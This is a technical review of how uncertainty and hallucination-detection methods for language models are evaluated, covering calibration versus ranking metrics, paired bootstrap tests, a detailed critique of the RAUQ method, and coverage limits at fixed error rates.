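### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is trained only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, and many recent models are further trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Each stage can change the probabilities that uncertainty scores rely on.

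Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, compared up to 20 open models from five providers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, instruction-tuned models tended to put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right, while base models spread it more. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral behaved like the instruction-tuned ones, but DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning models were less extreme. Müller and colleagues suspect that training procedures cause these differences, because they vary with the provider rather than with model size.

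A comparison that uses only base models may make token probabilities look more informative than they would be in a chat assistant. The LM-Polygraph benchmark tested most of its methods on base models, so its results for sequence probability need checking on instruction-tuned models.

Müller and colleagues tested four methods on instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of seven science and mathematics datasets and generated ten responses to every prompt, 685,000 in total. For multiple-choice questions, they showed the model one option at a time and asked it to reason about whether that option was correct, which reduces any preference for a particular letter or position.

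The study focused on calibration, and its results were:

- **Answer frequency**, the share of the ten responses that agree, was closely related to correctness on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions.
- **Verbalised confidence** mostly took a few high values and showed no meaningful relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. It was somewhat better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on difficult questions.
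- **P(True)** was close to 1 for most answers from several models, including wrong ones.
- **CCP** fell towards zero on long responses, because it multiplies a value for every token.

Tiny CCP values can still rank answers, so the CCP result is less damaging for selective generation than it sounds, although answer length will strongly influence the ranking. CCP had an above-average AUROC of 0.62 on Agnimo and colleagues' long answers, which suggests that the values still carry some information.

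Calibration can also look good when ranking is no better than chance. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.50. Müller and colleagues found real cases in which the average calibration error was low even though confidence was unrelated to correctness, and they recommend looking at the whole calibration plot. For selective generation, AUROC or PRR measures more directly how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

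Combining uncertainty signals may help with reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the two combined. On one set of problems, the AUROC for gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.81 with stated confidence and the fewest samples to 0.90 with the combination and the most samples. Part of that gain may come from the extra samples.

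### Long answers and the errors inside them

"Long-form" in Müller and colleagues' title refers to the reasoning before a short final answer. They labelled only the final answer, so their results do not show whether a score can find, for example, the three false claims in a biography containing 30 claims.

Answering that question requires labels for parts of an answer, and AUROC can then be calculated in two ways. Amit and colleagues distinguish macro-AUROC, which compares parts from all answers, from micro-AUROC, which compares only parts of the same answer. Suppose a model writes two answers of ten claims each, with nine correct claims in the easy answer and two in the difficult one. A score assigns an uncertainty of 0.1 to every claim in the easy answer and 0.9 to every claim in the difficult one. The macro-AUROC is 0.85 because most of the wrong claims are in the difficult answer, but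 the micro-AUROC is 0.50 because all claims within an answer have the same uncertainty.

Macro-AUROC suits a system that withholds whole answers, while micro-AUROC suits one that removes or highlights doubtful claims. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long answers that a program can check. Uncertainty scores often distinguished correct lines, such as rows of a matrix, from incorrect ones, but largely failed to do so for the individual entries.

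They also found that reasoning made answers more accurate but confidence rankings worse. Ou and colleagues' TriviaQA results for Qwen3-4B suggest that the effect on rankings depends on the method, since reasoning worsened them for sequence probability but improved them for the degree matrix. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning already determines the answer, so the model gives that answer high probability even when the reasoning is wrong. Each new sample generates its own reasoning and can reach a different answer. A comparison on a reasoning model should therefore include a sampling method and state whether token scores cover the reasoning, the final answer or both.

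### Models that hide their token probabilities

Many commercial services return few or no token probabilities, which leaves only black-box methods. (Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel, pose a related problem, because they have no left-to-right token probabilities at all, as Vazhentsev and colleagues explain.)

Ou and colleagues' uncertainty scores, averaged over the methods they could apply, did better on DeepSeek-V3's answers than on those of the four small models for TriviaQA and GSM8K, but worse for HumanEval. We can learn little about any one method from this comparison, because the set of usable methods and the model's accuracy both differ.

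*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one of its comparisons covers only 117 answers from Gemini and 187 from Claude. If a tenth of the 187 answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Strong models make few mistakes, so testing uncertainty methods on them requires more questions or harder ones.

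### Settings that can change the result

**Accuracy on the task.** When a model gets nearly all answers wrong, or nearly all right, a comparison depends on a handful of cases. Qwen3-1.7B got almost every GSM8K question wrong without reasoning, and 14 of the 16 methods Ou and colleagues tested had an AUROC below 0.50. Those scores reflect the few correct answers more than the quality of the methods. A task that the model gets right 20% to 80% of the time will usually provide enough right and wrong answers. This balance is easier to reach by choosing different questions for each model, but then differences between models may come from the questions.

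Base models often need example answers in the prompt to follow the required format. Müller and colleagues gave three in their test of option letters. Examples also make answers shorter and more uniform. In Janiak and colleagues' results for Llama, five short examples changed how well answer length worked as a score. A comparison should use the same prompt for every method and, if possible, repeat the main result with a second prompt.

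**Temperature.** Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model's three possible one-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, two samples agree 46% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two samples agree 65% of the time. Near zero, all samples are the same, so sampling methods can no longer distinguish between questions. The best temperature may differ between models, so an experimenter should choose it on separate data.

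Methods that compare sampled answers need more samples when the model is confident. If a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time, the probability that all samples give that answer is 0.59 with five samples, 0.35 with ten and 0.12 with twenty. With five samples, more than half of such questions therefore look as certain as one that the model always answers the same way. Results at two or three sample sizes show whether more samples would still improve a method.

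Feeding existing responses back through the model that wrote them, as Agnimo and colleagues did for RAGTruth, recovers the original token probabilities only if the prompt, its formatting and the model version are the same. Using a different model would measure the probability that model assigns to the text, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. A test on existing responses should be paired with one on new responses, because a deployed system has to score new ones.

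### A compact test set

Five parts would cover the main differences between tasks:

| Part | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Short questions drawn from Wikipedia, with refusals counted separately | Whether the score detects false claims in the simplest case |
| RAGTruth, with results for each of its tasks | Whether it detects unsupported content, judged by human labels, or only recognises the task |
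| Long answers split into claims, with macro- and micro-AUROC | Whether it finds bad answers, false claims within an answer, or both |
| Questions about nonexistent things, mixed with similar questions about obscure real ones | Whether it responds to a false premise or merely to rare names and refusals |
| Mathematics or another task with exact labels | Whether its advantage survives when labelling errors are rare |

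The real subjects in the fourth part are important because an uncertainty score that is high for every unfamiliar name would perform well on invented bookshops, but would also lead a system to withhold correct answers about small bookshops that exist. A comparison can leave out translation and multiple choice unless the method is meant for them, since they add little information about hallucination.

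Three models are a reasonable minimum: a recent instruction-tuned open model, a reasoning model from a different family, and a commercial model for the text-only methods. A claim about the effect of model size requires at least two sizes from the same family, because models from different families also differ in their training. A paper on a method that needs internal states can omit the commercial model, but it should then limit its claims to open models.

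A comparison should report results for each combination of task and model separately, with the average as a supplement. An average of 0.60 could come from a score that always reaches 0.60, or from one that reaches 0.80 on short questions and 0.40 on supplied texts. A user could get a small benefit from the consistent score anywhere, but should not use the variable one on supplied texts, where it would withhold the better answers.

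The computation is manageable for a research group. Agnimo and colleagues used about 700 hours of GPU time for four tasks, three models and all their scores. A study with one new method and a dozen baselines would need fewer scores, so the same GPU time could cover larger models or more questions.

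## When does a reported gain show that one method is better?

Even when a comparison covers suitable tasks and models, one method's lead could disappear with a different sample of test questions. How strongly the lead suggests that the method is better depends on its sampling error, how the paper averaged its results, and whether the researchers chose the method's settings using the same benchmark they tested it on.

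### Sampling error

An AUROC measured on a test set is an estimate of the value that an unlimited supply of answers would give. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error (SE). For an AUROC of A, measured on w wrong and r right answers,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × r)

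Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers both get higher uncertainty scores than a randomly chosen right one. Q₂ is the probability that one wrong answer gets a higher score than two right ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, which for an AUROC of 0.75 gives:

| Wrong answers | Right answers | 95% margin |
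|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.02 |
| 200 | 1,800 | ±0.04 |
| 200 | 200 | ±0.05 |
| 15 | 15 | ±0.18 |

Adding 1,600 right answers to a set with 200 wrong ones reduces the margin of error only a little, because the rarer kind of answer limits how precise the estimate can be.

Published intervals are similar in size. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.736 for one detector on 2,000 test items, with an interval of 0.715 to 0.757. *OpenHalDet* (2026) reports an interval of 0.72 to 0.76 for verbalised confidence with a small Llama model on TriviaQA, and a wider one of 0.51 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

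Detecting smaller differences between methods takes far more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 takes 565 wrong and 565 right answers per method. By the same formula, a difference between 0.75 and 0.77 takes about 3,600 of each. These numbers apply when each method scores a separate set of answers, and Hanley and McNeil warn against using them when both methods score the same ones.

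### The paired bootstrap

Methods in a selective-generation test almost always score the same answers, so their AUROCs are correlated. If a test set happens to contain many easy cases, both AUROCs rise and the difference between them changes much less. Hanley and McNeil's *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this correlation, which reduces the standard error of the difference.

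One method can be measurably better than another even when their separate 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two methods have AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.75 on 200 wrong and 200 right answers, so that their intervals overlap. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.04 would have a margin of ±0.07, which includes zero. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the margin shrinks to ±0.03, which rules out a difference of zero.

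The paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation without a formula, and it works for PRR as well as AUROC:

1. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric for both methods on this same draw. For PRR, recompute the random and oracle areas too.
3. Record the difference between the two methods.
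4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and sort the differences.
5. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval for the lead.

If one question has several answers or claims, they should stay together in every draw because they are not independent. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies this resampling to differences in AUROC and discards draws in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. DeLong's test is an alternative for AUROC that needs no resampling. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses both methods, but leaves two baselines out of its significance tests because they have scores for only 1,376 of the 1,953 test examples.

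*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) is a good example of the bootstrap in use. Its first-token confidence measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at the first meaningful token of the answer. The paper compares this with semantic agreement, the share of sampled answers that mean the same as the returned one. Over three models and 1,000 questions each from PopQA (questions about entities of varying popularity) and TriviaQA, first-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820 and semantic agreement 0.793.

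With Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, first-token confidence led semantic agreement by 0.028. An unpaired calculation gives a margin of error of about ±0.03, which suggests the lead could be chance, but in the paired bootstrap semantic agreement came out ahead in only 8 of 1,000 draws. The lead was significant in just three of the six combinations of dataset and model, so Gabriel and Wang describe their method as matching semantic agreement. This description is appropriately cautious, although failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two methods are equal. A bootstrap of the mean lead over all six combinations would have been more precise than six separate tests. Gabriel and Wang also left out sequence probability, the most obvious method to compare against for short answers.

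Running many tests also produces false positives. A table with 15 baselines, 12 datasets and four models contains 720 comparisons with a new method. If all the methods were equally good, about 36 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so with six tests the threshold is about 0.8%. Two of Gabriel and Wang's three significant results remain significant at that threshold. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* makes no correction and calls its intervals exploratory, which is also reasonable.

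Even a careful bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions. *OpenHalDet* says that its intervals exclude variation from regenerating the answers, relabelling them or refitting the detectors. Disagreement between LLM judges, for example, adds uncertainty that these intervals miss.

### One number from many datasets

Suppose method A has PRRs of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30 on three datasets, and method B has 0.35 on each. A has the higher mean, 0.40 against 0.35, but B scores higher on two of the three datasets and so has the better mean rank, 1.33 against 1.67. The mean depends on the size of each lead, so one large win can outweigh several small losses. The mean rank counts a lead of 0.25 the same as a lead of 0.05.

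Mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the table. If the table also included two methods that scored 0.50 and 0.45 on the first dataset and 0.20 on the others, B would drop to fourth on the first dataset. Its mean rank would become 2.00, while A's would stay at 1.67. A would then rank above B, although neither method's results had changed.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* proposes Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every method starts at 1,000 points. At each step, the procedure picks a combination of dataset and model and two methods at random, and the one with the higher AUROC wins the game. The expected result for A against B is

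E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

and A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With K = 2, the first winner gains one point. Ielanskyi and colleagues run 100,000 such games and average the ratings over the last 1,000. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method does better on a randomly chosen combination. In the original example with two methods, B wins two games in three and settles about 120 points above A.

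Elo ratings can compare methods that were tested on only partly overlapping datasets, which is awkward with mean ranks. When every method has been tested on every dataset, Elo ratings and mean ranks give essentially the same order, because both depend only on which method does better in each comparison. A win by 0.001 therefore counts as much as a win by 0.30, even if the smaller difference is noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues report separate Elo ratings for different tasks and model types as well as an overall rating.

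The ranking of methods can also depend on how results are combined within a dataset. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses cross-validation, in which each part of the data, or fold, serves once as the test set. On a set of long answers with only 30 questions, a method called Gated Hybrid ranks first, with an AUROC of 0.731, when AUROC is averaged across folds. When all the scores are pooled before computing AUROC, Gated Hybrid drops to 0.688 and a version of CoCoA ranks first with 0.728. With so few questions, neither result shows which method is better.

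A paper should report the results for each dataset, the mean lead with a paired interval, and the number of datasets on which the method wins. A reader who knows what mix of tasks to expect can then weight the dataset results to match.

### How RAUQ works

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) is a good case for applying these checks because the paper that presents it, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, tests it unusually widely. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

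Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which separately compute how much to draw on each earlier token. RAUQ is based on the observation that some heads usually put a lot of attention weight on the previous token, but much less when the model writes something false. In the RAUQ paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B is asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait and answers with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. At the word "falcon", one such head's attention to the previous token drops sharply.

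The method has four steps:

1. In each of the middle layers, pick the head with the highest average attention from each answer token to the one before it.
2. Set the confidence of the first token to its probability. For every later token, compute cᵢ = α × pᵢ + (1 − α) × aᵢ × cᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the chosen head's attention to the previous token, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.
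3. Average −ln cᵢ over the tokens of the answer to get one uncertainty score per layer.
4. Return the highest of these scores.

In a worked example, the answer "Haruki Murakami" has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and α is 0.2. If a layer's attention values are 0.6 and 0.7, the confidences are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, and the layer's score is 0.84. If the last attention value in another layer is only 0.1, its third confidence falls to 0.21 and its score rises to 1.05. With just these two layers, RAUQ would return the higher score, 1.05. In the second step, low confidence in "Har" lowers the confidence of later tokens, much as in TAD, but RAUQ needs no labels. With α = 1, attention would have no effect and the score would be the logarithm of perplexity.

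Averaging over tokens does not fully remove the effect of length. Suppose every token has a probability of 1, every attention value is 0.6 and α = 0.2. A one-token answer then scores 0, a three-token answer 0.34 and a ten-token answer 0.74. The score rises because the first token has full confidence and the confidence of each later token moves closer to a lower level set by the attention values.

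### Where RAUQ leads

RAUQ's developers used seven question-answering datasets, three for summarisation and two for translation. They tested nine models and compared RAUQ with 15 baselines, using PRR up to 50% rejection. The main results cover four base models. This table shows RAUQ's mean PRR for each task and its lead over the best baseline:

| Model | Questions | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
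| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 (+0.049) | 0.428 (+0.009) | 0.452 (+0.037) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.358 (+0.002) | 0.213 (−0.040) | 0.438 (+0.032) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.421 (+0.005) | 0.392 (+0.017) | 0.473 (+0.051) |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.392 (+0.034) | 0.181 (−0.011) | 0.465 (+0.026) |

RAUQ comes first in ten of the twelve cells. On summarisation, it comes second to perplexity with Qwen and second to AttentionScore with Falcon. Its mean PRR across all twelve is 0.384, compared with 0.357 for perplexity, the next best method.

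The paper describes RAUQ's leads on question answering and translation as sizable for all four models. That fits translation, but on question answering the lead is only 0.002 with Qwen and 0.005 with Gemma. RAUQ is the sole leader in 13 of the 48 combinations of dataset and model, including seven of the eight for translation but only four of the 28 for question answering. It has the best average on question answering because it rarely does badly, while its rivals win on some datasets and do badly on others. This consistency is an advantage for someone who doesn't know which questions to expect.

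RAUQ does less well on question answering when measured by AUROC. It beats the best baseline by 0.006 with Llama and 0.002 with Falcon, but trails it by 0.003 with Qwen and 0.001 with Gemma. On translation, it still beats the best baseline with all four models, by 0.002 to 0.019.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results in the main text or the appendices. If we roughly assume that the paired margin for PRR is ±0.04 on each dataset and that the datasets are independent, the margin would be about ±0.015 for a mean over seven datasets and ±0.03 for a mean over two. The question-answering leads with Qwen and Gemma would then be well within the margin, while the translation lead of 0.051 would be outside it.

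The paper also gives three different values for RAUQ's mean PRR over the 12 datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, without explaining why they differ: 0.413 in the main results, 0.395 in a test of fixed attention heads and 0.388 in a test of confidence signals. The values differ most on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where they are 0.452, 0.189 and 0.157. The gap between the highest and lowest means, 0.025, is almost as large as RAUQ's overall lead over perplexity.

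### Labels and settings

AlignScore produced most of the quality scores behind these results, and COMET produced those for translations. RAUQ's developers used AlignScore to check whether the source document supports each summary, which is closer to measuring hallucination than comparing it with a reference summary. If AlignScore favours methods based on entailment, it would help RAUQ's rivals more than RAUQ. COMET is a greater concern because RAUQ's clearest leads are on translation, where the paper has no second set of labels.

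The paper doesn't include a length baseline. One would have been useful because RAUQ with α = 0.2 can give longer answers higher uncertainty even when every token has probability 1. Without one, readers can't tell how much of RAUQ's PRR on free-form answers comes from length.

RAUQ's developers chose α = 0.2 using Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of data from outside the test domains and kept it for all the base models, which is good practice. But they also used Llama's results on the test datasets to compare other design choices, such as taking the maximum over layers, which beat taking the median by 0.001 on average. Averaged over all 12 datasets, RAUQ's lead over the best baseline is 0.043 with Llama, 0.030 with Gemma, 0.025 with Falcon and 0.004 with Qwen. The lead may be largest with Llama because some of the choices suited that model in particular, but four models are too few to be sure.

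For instruction-tuned models, α is 0.9, and the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the next-token distribution replaces the token's probability. This value can be much larger than 1, so the same α would give attention a different weight than it would with a probability. The paper does not identify the data used to choose 0.9.

The choice of signal matters more. The developers compared the two signals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 11 test datasets, where the entropy version had a mean PRR of 0.400 and the probability version 0.367. They then reported the entropy version's results on those same datasets as RAUQ's performance:

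| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Questions | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ, entropy signal | 0.490 | 0.150 | 0.505 |
| RAUQ, probability signal | 0.451 | 0.147 | 0.444 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.458 | 0.144 | 0.478 |

With the original signal, RAUQ would have done worse than mean token entropy on two of the three tasks. The other instruction-tuned model, GPT-OSS 20B, is a better test because the paper reports no comparison of signals on it. On that model, RAUQ's mean over the three tasks is 0.376, compared with 0.370 for mean token entropy. The tables for the base models leave out mean token entropy.

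Seleznyov and colleagues retested RAUQ on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ten datasets and other quality scores, including ROUGE-L and BLEU. RAUQ's mean PRR was 0.546, compared with 0.544 for sequence probability. RAUQ beat sequence probability on all four translation datasets, by 0.012 to 0.018, but mean token entropy did slightly better than RAUQ on each. RAUQ's advantage over sequence probability on translation therefore seems real, but simpler methods may have the same advantage.

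RAUQ also misses confident errors. Its developers examined the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest uncertainty and the 20 with the lowest. They found that 95% of the most uncertain answers were wrong, but so were half of the least uncertain ones, mostly because they repeated common misconceptions.

### Trained rivals and running time

How RAUQ compares with supervised detectors depends on their training data. The RAUQ paper compares the method with seven of these detectors on ten datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. When the detectors were trained on the target task, TAD reached a mean PRR of 0.538, compared with 0.432 for RAUQ. That gap is about four times RAUQ's overall lead over perplexity, though the paper says that RAUQ "slightly underperforms" in this setting. TAD is the better choice for a user with suitable labels.

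When the supervised detectors were trained on all the datasets except the one being tested, the best of them reached only 0.279, far below RAUQ. Perplexity averages 0.385 on the same ten datasets and sequence probability 0.368, so both would also have beaten every supervised detector. RAUQ's lead over the detectors therefore mainly confirms how badly they transfer to datasets they weren't trained on.

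RAUQ's clearest advantage over sampling methods is speed. Generating an answer took 1.16 seconds on average on one H100, a data-centre GPU. RAUQ added 0.3% to that time, while semantic entropy added 450% and SAR 820%. For 100,000 answers, generation alone would take about 32 hours, to which RAUQ would add six minutes and semantic entropy 146 hours. RAUQ also ranked answers better than semantic entropy on average, so semantic entropy's extra time would bring no benefit on these tasks.

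The measurements come from processing one question at a time. A server that generates several samples in parallel could reduce the user's wait, but it would still do most of the extra computation. RAUQ has a practical drawback because it needs attention weights, which many fast implementations of attention never store. An operator should compare a method's running time with that of the system they would otherwise run.

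A more demanding test compares RAUQ with methods that need equally little computation, such as perplexity, sequence probability and first-token confidence. All three need only one answer, whereas the semantic agreement score in Gabriel and Wang's test needs eleven. Even a small gain over these methods is worth 0.3% more time if it is reliable on the intended task. Without such a gain, RAUQ's advantage over semantic entropy is not a reason to choose it over them.

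### Tuning on the benchmark

Picking the best of many variants of a method by their test scores inflates the reported score, as does picking a probe's best layer on the test set. Even on a test set of 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, the best of 1,000 variants that all have a true AUROC of 0.75 would score about 0.785 if the sampling errors in their scores were independent. Papers rarely report how many variants the researchers tried.

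Seleznyov and colleagues automated this search in April 2026. They gave a language model a description of the task and examples of existing uncertainty methods, and had it write new ones as short Python programs. The search scored each program on PopQA and included some of the better ones in later prompts. Most runs started from sequence probability and produced two candidates per round for 500 rounds. They did 20 runs with gpt-oss-120b and 10 with Claude models.

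A search on this scale could easily overfit, so the researchers shortlisted programs on separate validation data and tested them on new PopQA questions and eight other datasets. The task was to detect false claims of 10 to 25 tokens. In a paired bootstrap with a Bonferroni correction, the best programs beat sequence probability on six of the nine datasets and tied on one. The best Claude-written program had an AUROC of 0.84 on the PopQA training data and 0.83 on the test data, so it had not merely adapted to the training questions.

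However, that program was the best of 30 on the test data, so its result is still somewhat inflated. The researchers suggest the program ranked 15th as a fairer representative. Its AUROC on the PopQA test set was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for sequence probability, so the gain on PopQA does not depend on choosing the best program.

The programs were useful for short claims but transferred less well to selective generation, where whole answers are graded by quality. There, the best Claude-written program had a mean PRR of 0.543 and the 15th had 0.537, both below sequence probability's 0.544. Programs evolved on training data for selective generation matched or slightly exceeded existing methods.

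Researchers who design methods by hand run the same risk more slowly. When many groups develop methods on TriviaQA and CoQA and publish the ones that do well there, the field is selecting methods by their scores on those datasets, even if each group tests its own method properly. The best protection is to fix every setting and then test once on datasets and models that were not used in the design. Reporting how many variants were tried also helps.

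### What a gain of a given size supports

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A lead whose paired interval includes zero | No claim about which method is better; cost can decide |
| A clear lead on one dataset with one model | Using the method for that kind of task and model |
| A clear lead on average, but wins on only a minority of datasets | Using it as a default when the task is unknown |
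| Clear leads on most datasets, including new ones, with several models and two kinds of labels | A general claim that the method is better |

A fixed cut-off such as 0.02 is not enough to judge whether a gain is real or useful. A lead of 0.02 in AUROC can be convincing with 10,000 answers but may be due to chance with 400. It can also be too small to matter in practice if the better method needs ten extra samples per answer.

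RAUQ's results on translation with base models come closest to the last row, with leads of 0.026 to 0.051 on four models, but they come from only two datasets and one quality score. Its results on questions fit the third row at best, because the lead nearly disappears on two of the four models and when measured by AUROC. Together, these results justify adding RAUQ to the baselines when internal states are available, and testing it against perplexity and mean token entropy before relying on it.

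## Does a better ranking make answers safe to accept at a fixed error rate?

A better ranking doesn't by itself make answers safe to accept at a fixed error rate. An operator who wants at most 5% of the returned answers to be wrong has to choose an uncertainty threshold for withholding answers. The error rate at that threshold also depends on how often the model is wrong, which answers happened to be used to set the threshold, and whether later questions resemble the earlier ones.

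### From a ranking to a threshold

The operator starts with a calibration set of answers whose correctness is known, sorts them by uncertainty score, and computes the error rate among the accepted answers at every possible threshold. Phillips and colleagues then pick the largest threshold at which the observed error rate is no higher than the target. The system applies this fixed threshold to unchecked answers.

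Suppose the chosen threshold accepts 200 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but another 200 accepted answers from the same source could easily contain 6 errors or 15. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the count. If the true rate were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or fewer errors, and if it were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 10 or more. For 10 errors in 200 answers, the interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the 5% target. With 100 errors in 2,000 accepted answers, it would run from about 4% to 6%.

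The interval is also slightly optimistic here because it is calculated as if the operator had fixed the threshold before looking at the data. An operator who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes will tend to pick one where the calibration answers contained few errors by chance.

### Why a good AUROC is not enough

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong, but the error rate among accepted answers does. If a model is right 95% of the time, the system can return every answer at a 5% error rate, even with a random uncertainty score. The system has to withhold many answers to reach 5% if the model is right only half the time, even with a good score.

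The limit is easy to calculate. A perfect score would accept all the right answers first and then add wrong ones until they made up the permitted share *r* of the accepted answers. If the model's accuracy is *a*, the highest possible coverage is therefore

a / (1 − r)

as long as this is below 1. At a permitted error rate of 20%, a model with 48% accuracy could answer at most 60% of questions, and one with 71% accuracy could answer 89%.

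Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured both ranking and coverage for 12 open models that answer questions about images. The models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and their average accuracies ranged from 48% to 71%. The table shows how much the results varied between 12 uncertainty methods and between the 12 models:

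| | Range across methods | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Coverage at a 20% error rate | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.61 |

Seifi and colleagues conclude that the choice of method mainly determines how well a system ranks its answers, while the choice of model mainly determines how many it can return. The evidence for the claim about models is stronger. The range across methods includes several weak ones, whereas each model's figure averages three of the better methods. Among those three, mean AUROC, which measures ranking, varied only from 0.67 to 0.74, about as much as it did between models. Their mean coverage, the share of answers returned, varied from 0.36 to 0.46, far less than coverage varied between models.

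A better score could still raise coverage a great deal. On long answers, the best method reached a coverage of 0.36, while a perfect score would have reached 0.70. On short answers, the figures were 0.51 and 0.78. Even these results are somewhat favourable, because Seifi and colleagues chose each coverage threshold using the test answers. They judge that no method they tested allows enough coverage for safe deployment, even if one in five accepted answers can be wrong.

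### Errors that a model repeats every time

A second problem is that AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while meeting a strict error target depends on the most confident answers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for 500 of them because all the samples agreed, and 50 of those 500 are wrong. If the score ranks the other 500 perfectly, with all 250 right answers ahead of all 250 wrong ones, its AUROC is a high 0.89, but no threshold can meet a 5% error target. The threshold with the lowest error rate accepts 750 answers, including the 50 confident errors, and 6.7% of them are wrong.

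Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). For each question, they generated one answer to be judged and ten samples for semantic entropy. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. A correctness probe, trained on hidden states to predict whether the answer would be right, gave these answers different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier.

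The researchers used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing thresholds and 15% for testing. To measure how closely a system meets its targets, they define the target calibration error (TCE):

TCE = average of |error rate among accepted test answers − target error rate|

over targets from 5% to 30%. If a system had error rates of 16% and 21% at targets of 10% and 20%, its TCE over those two targets would be 0.035. The results on TriviaQA were:

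| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both combined | TCE, semantic entropy | TCE, probe | TCE, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

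Semantic entropy ranks answers better than the probe does for Llama but worse for Qwen. For Gemma, the two have the same AUROC, but semantic entropy misses its error targets by an average of 21.5 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the probe. For Qwen, the combined score has the highest AUROC of the three but also the worst TCE.

Phillips and colleagues also combined the correctness probe with two scores that take less compute, the logarithm of perplexity and a semantic entropy probe. They conclude that adding the correctness probe generally improves both ranking and TCE, which is true for these two scores. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it raised the AUROC of perplexity in ten and of the semantic entropy probe in nine, and it lowered the TCE of each in eight. But when they added it to full semantic entropy, AUROC and TCE each improved in only five of the 12. Averaged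 over the four models, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA but fell on the two medical datasets.

This may be partly because Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the combination on the same answers, which may give the probe too much weight in the combination. They acknowledge that this overlap is a source of mild bias. For Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and the probe 0.57. The combination had an AUROC of 0.63, closer to the probe's.

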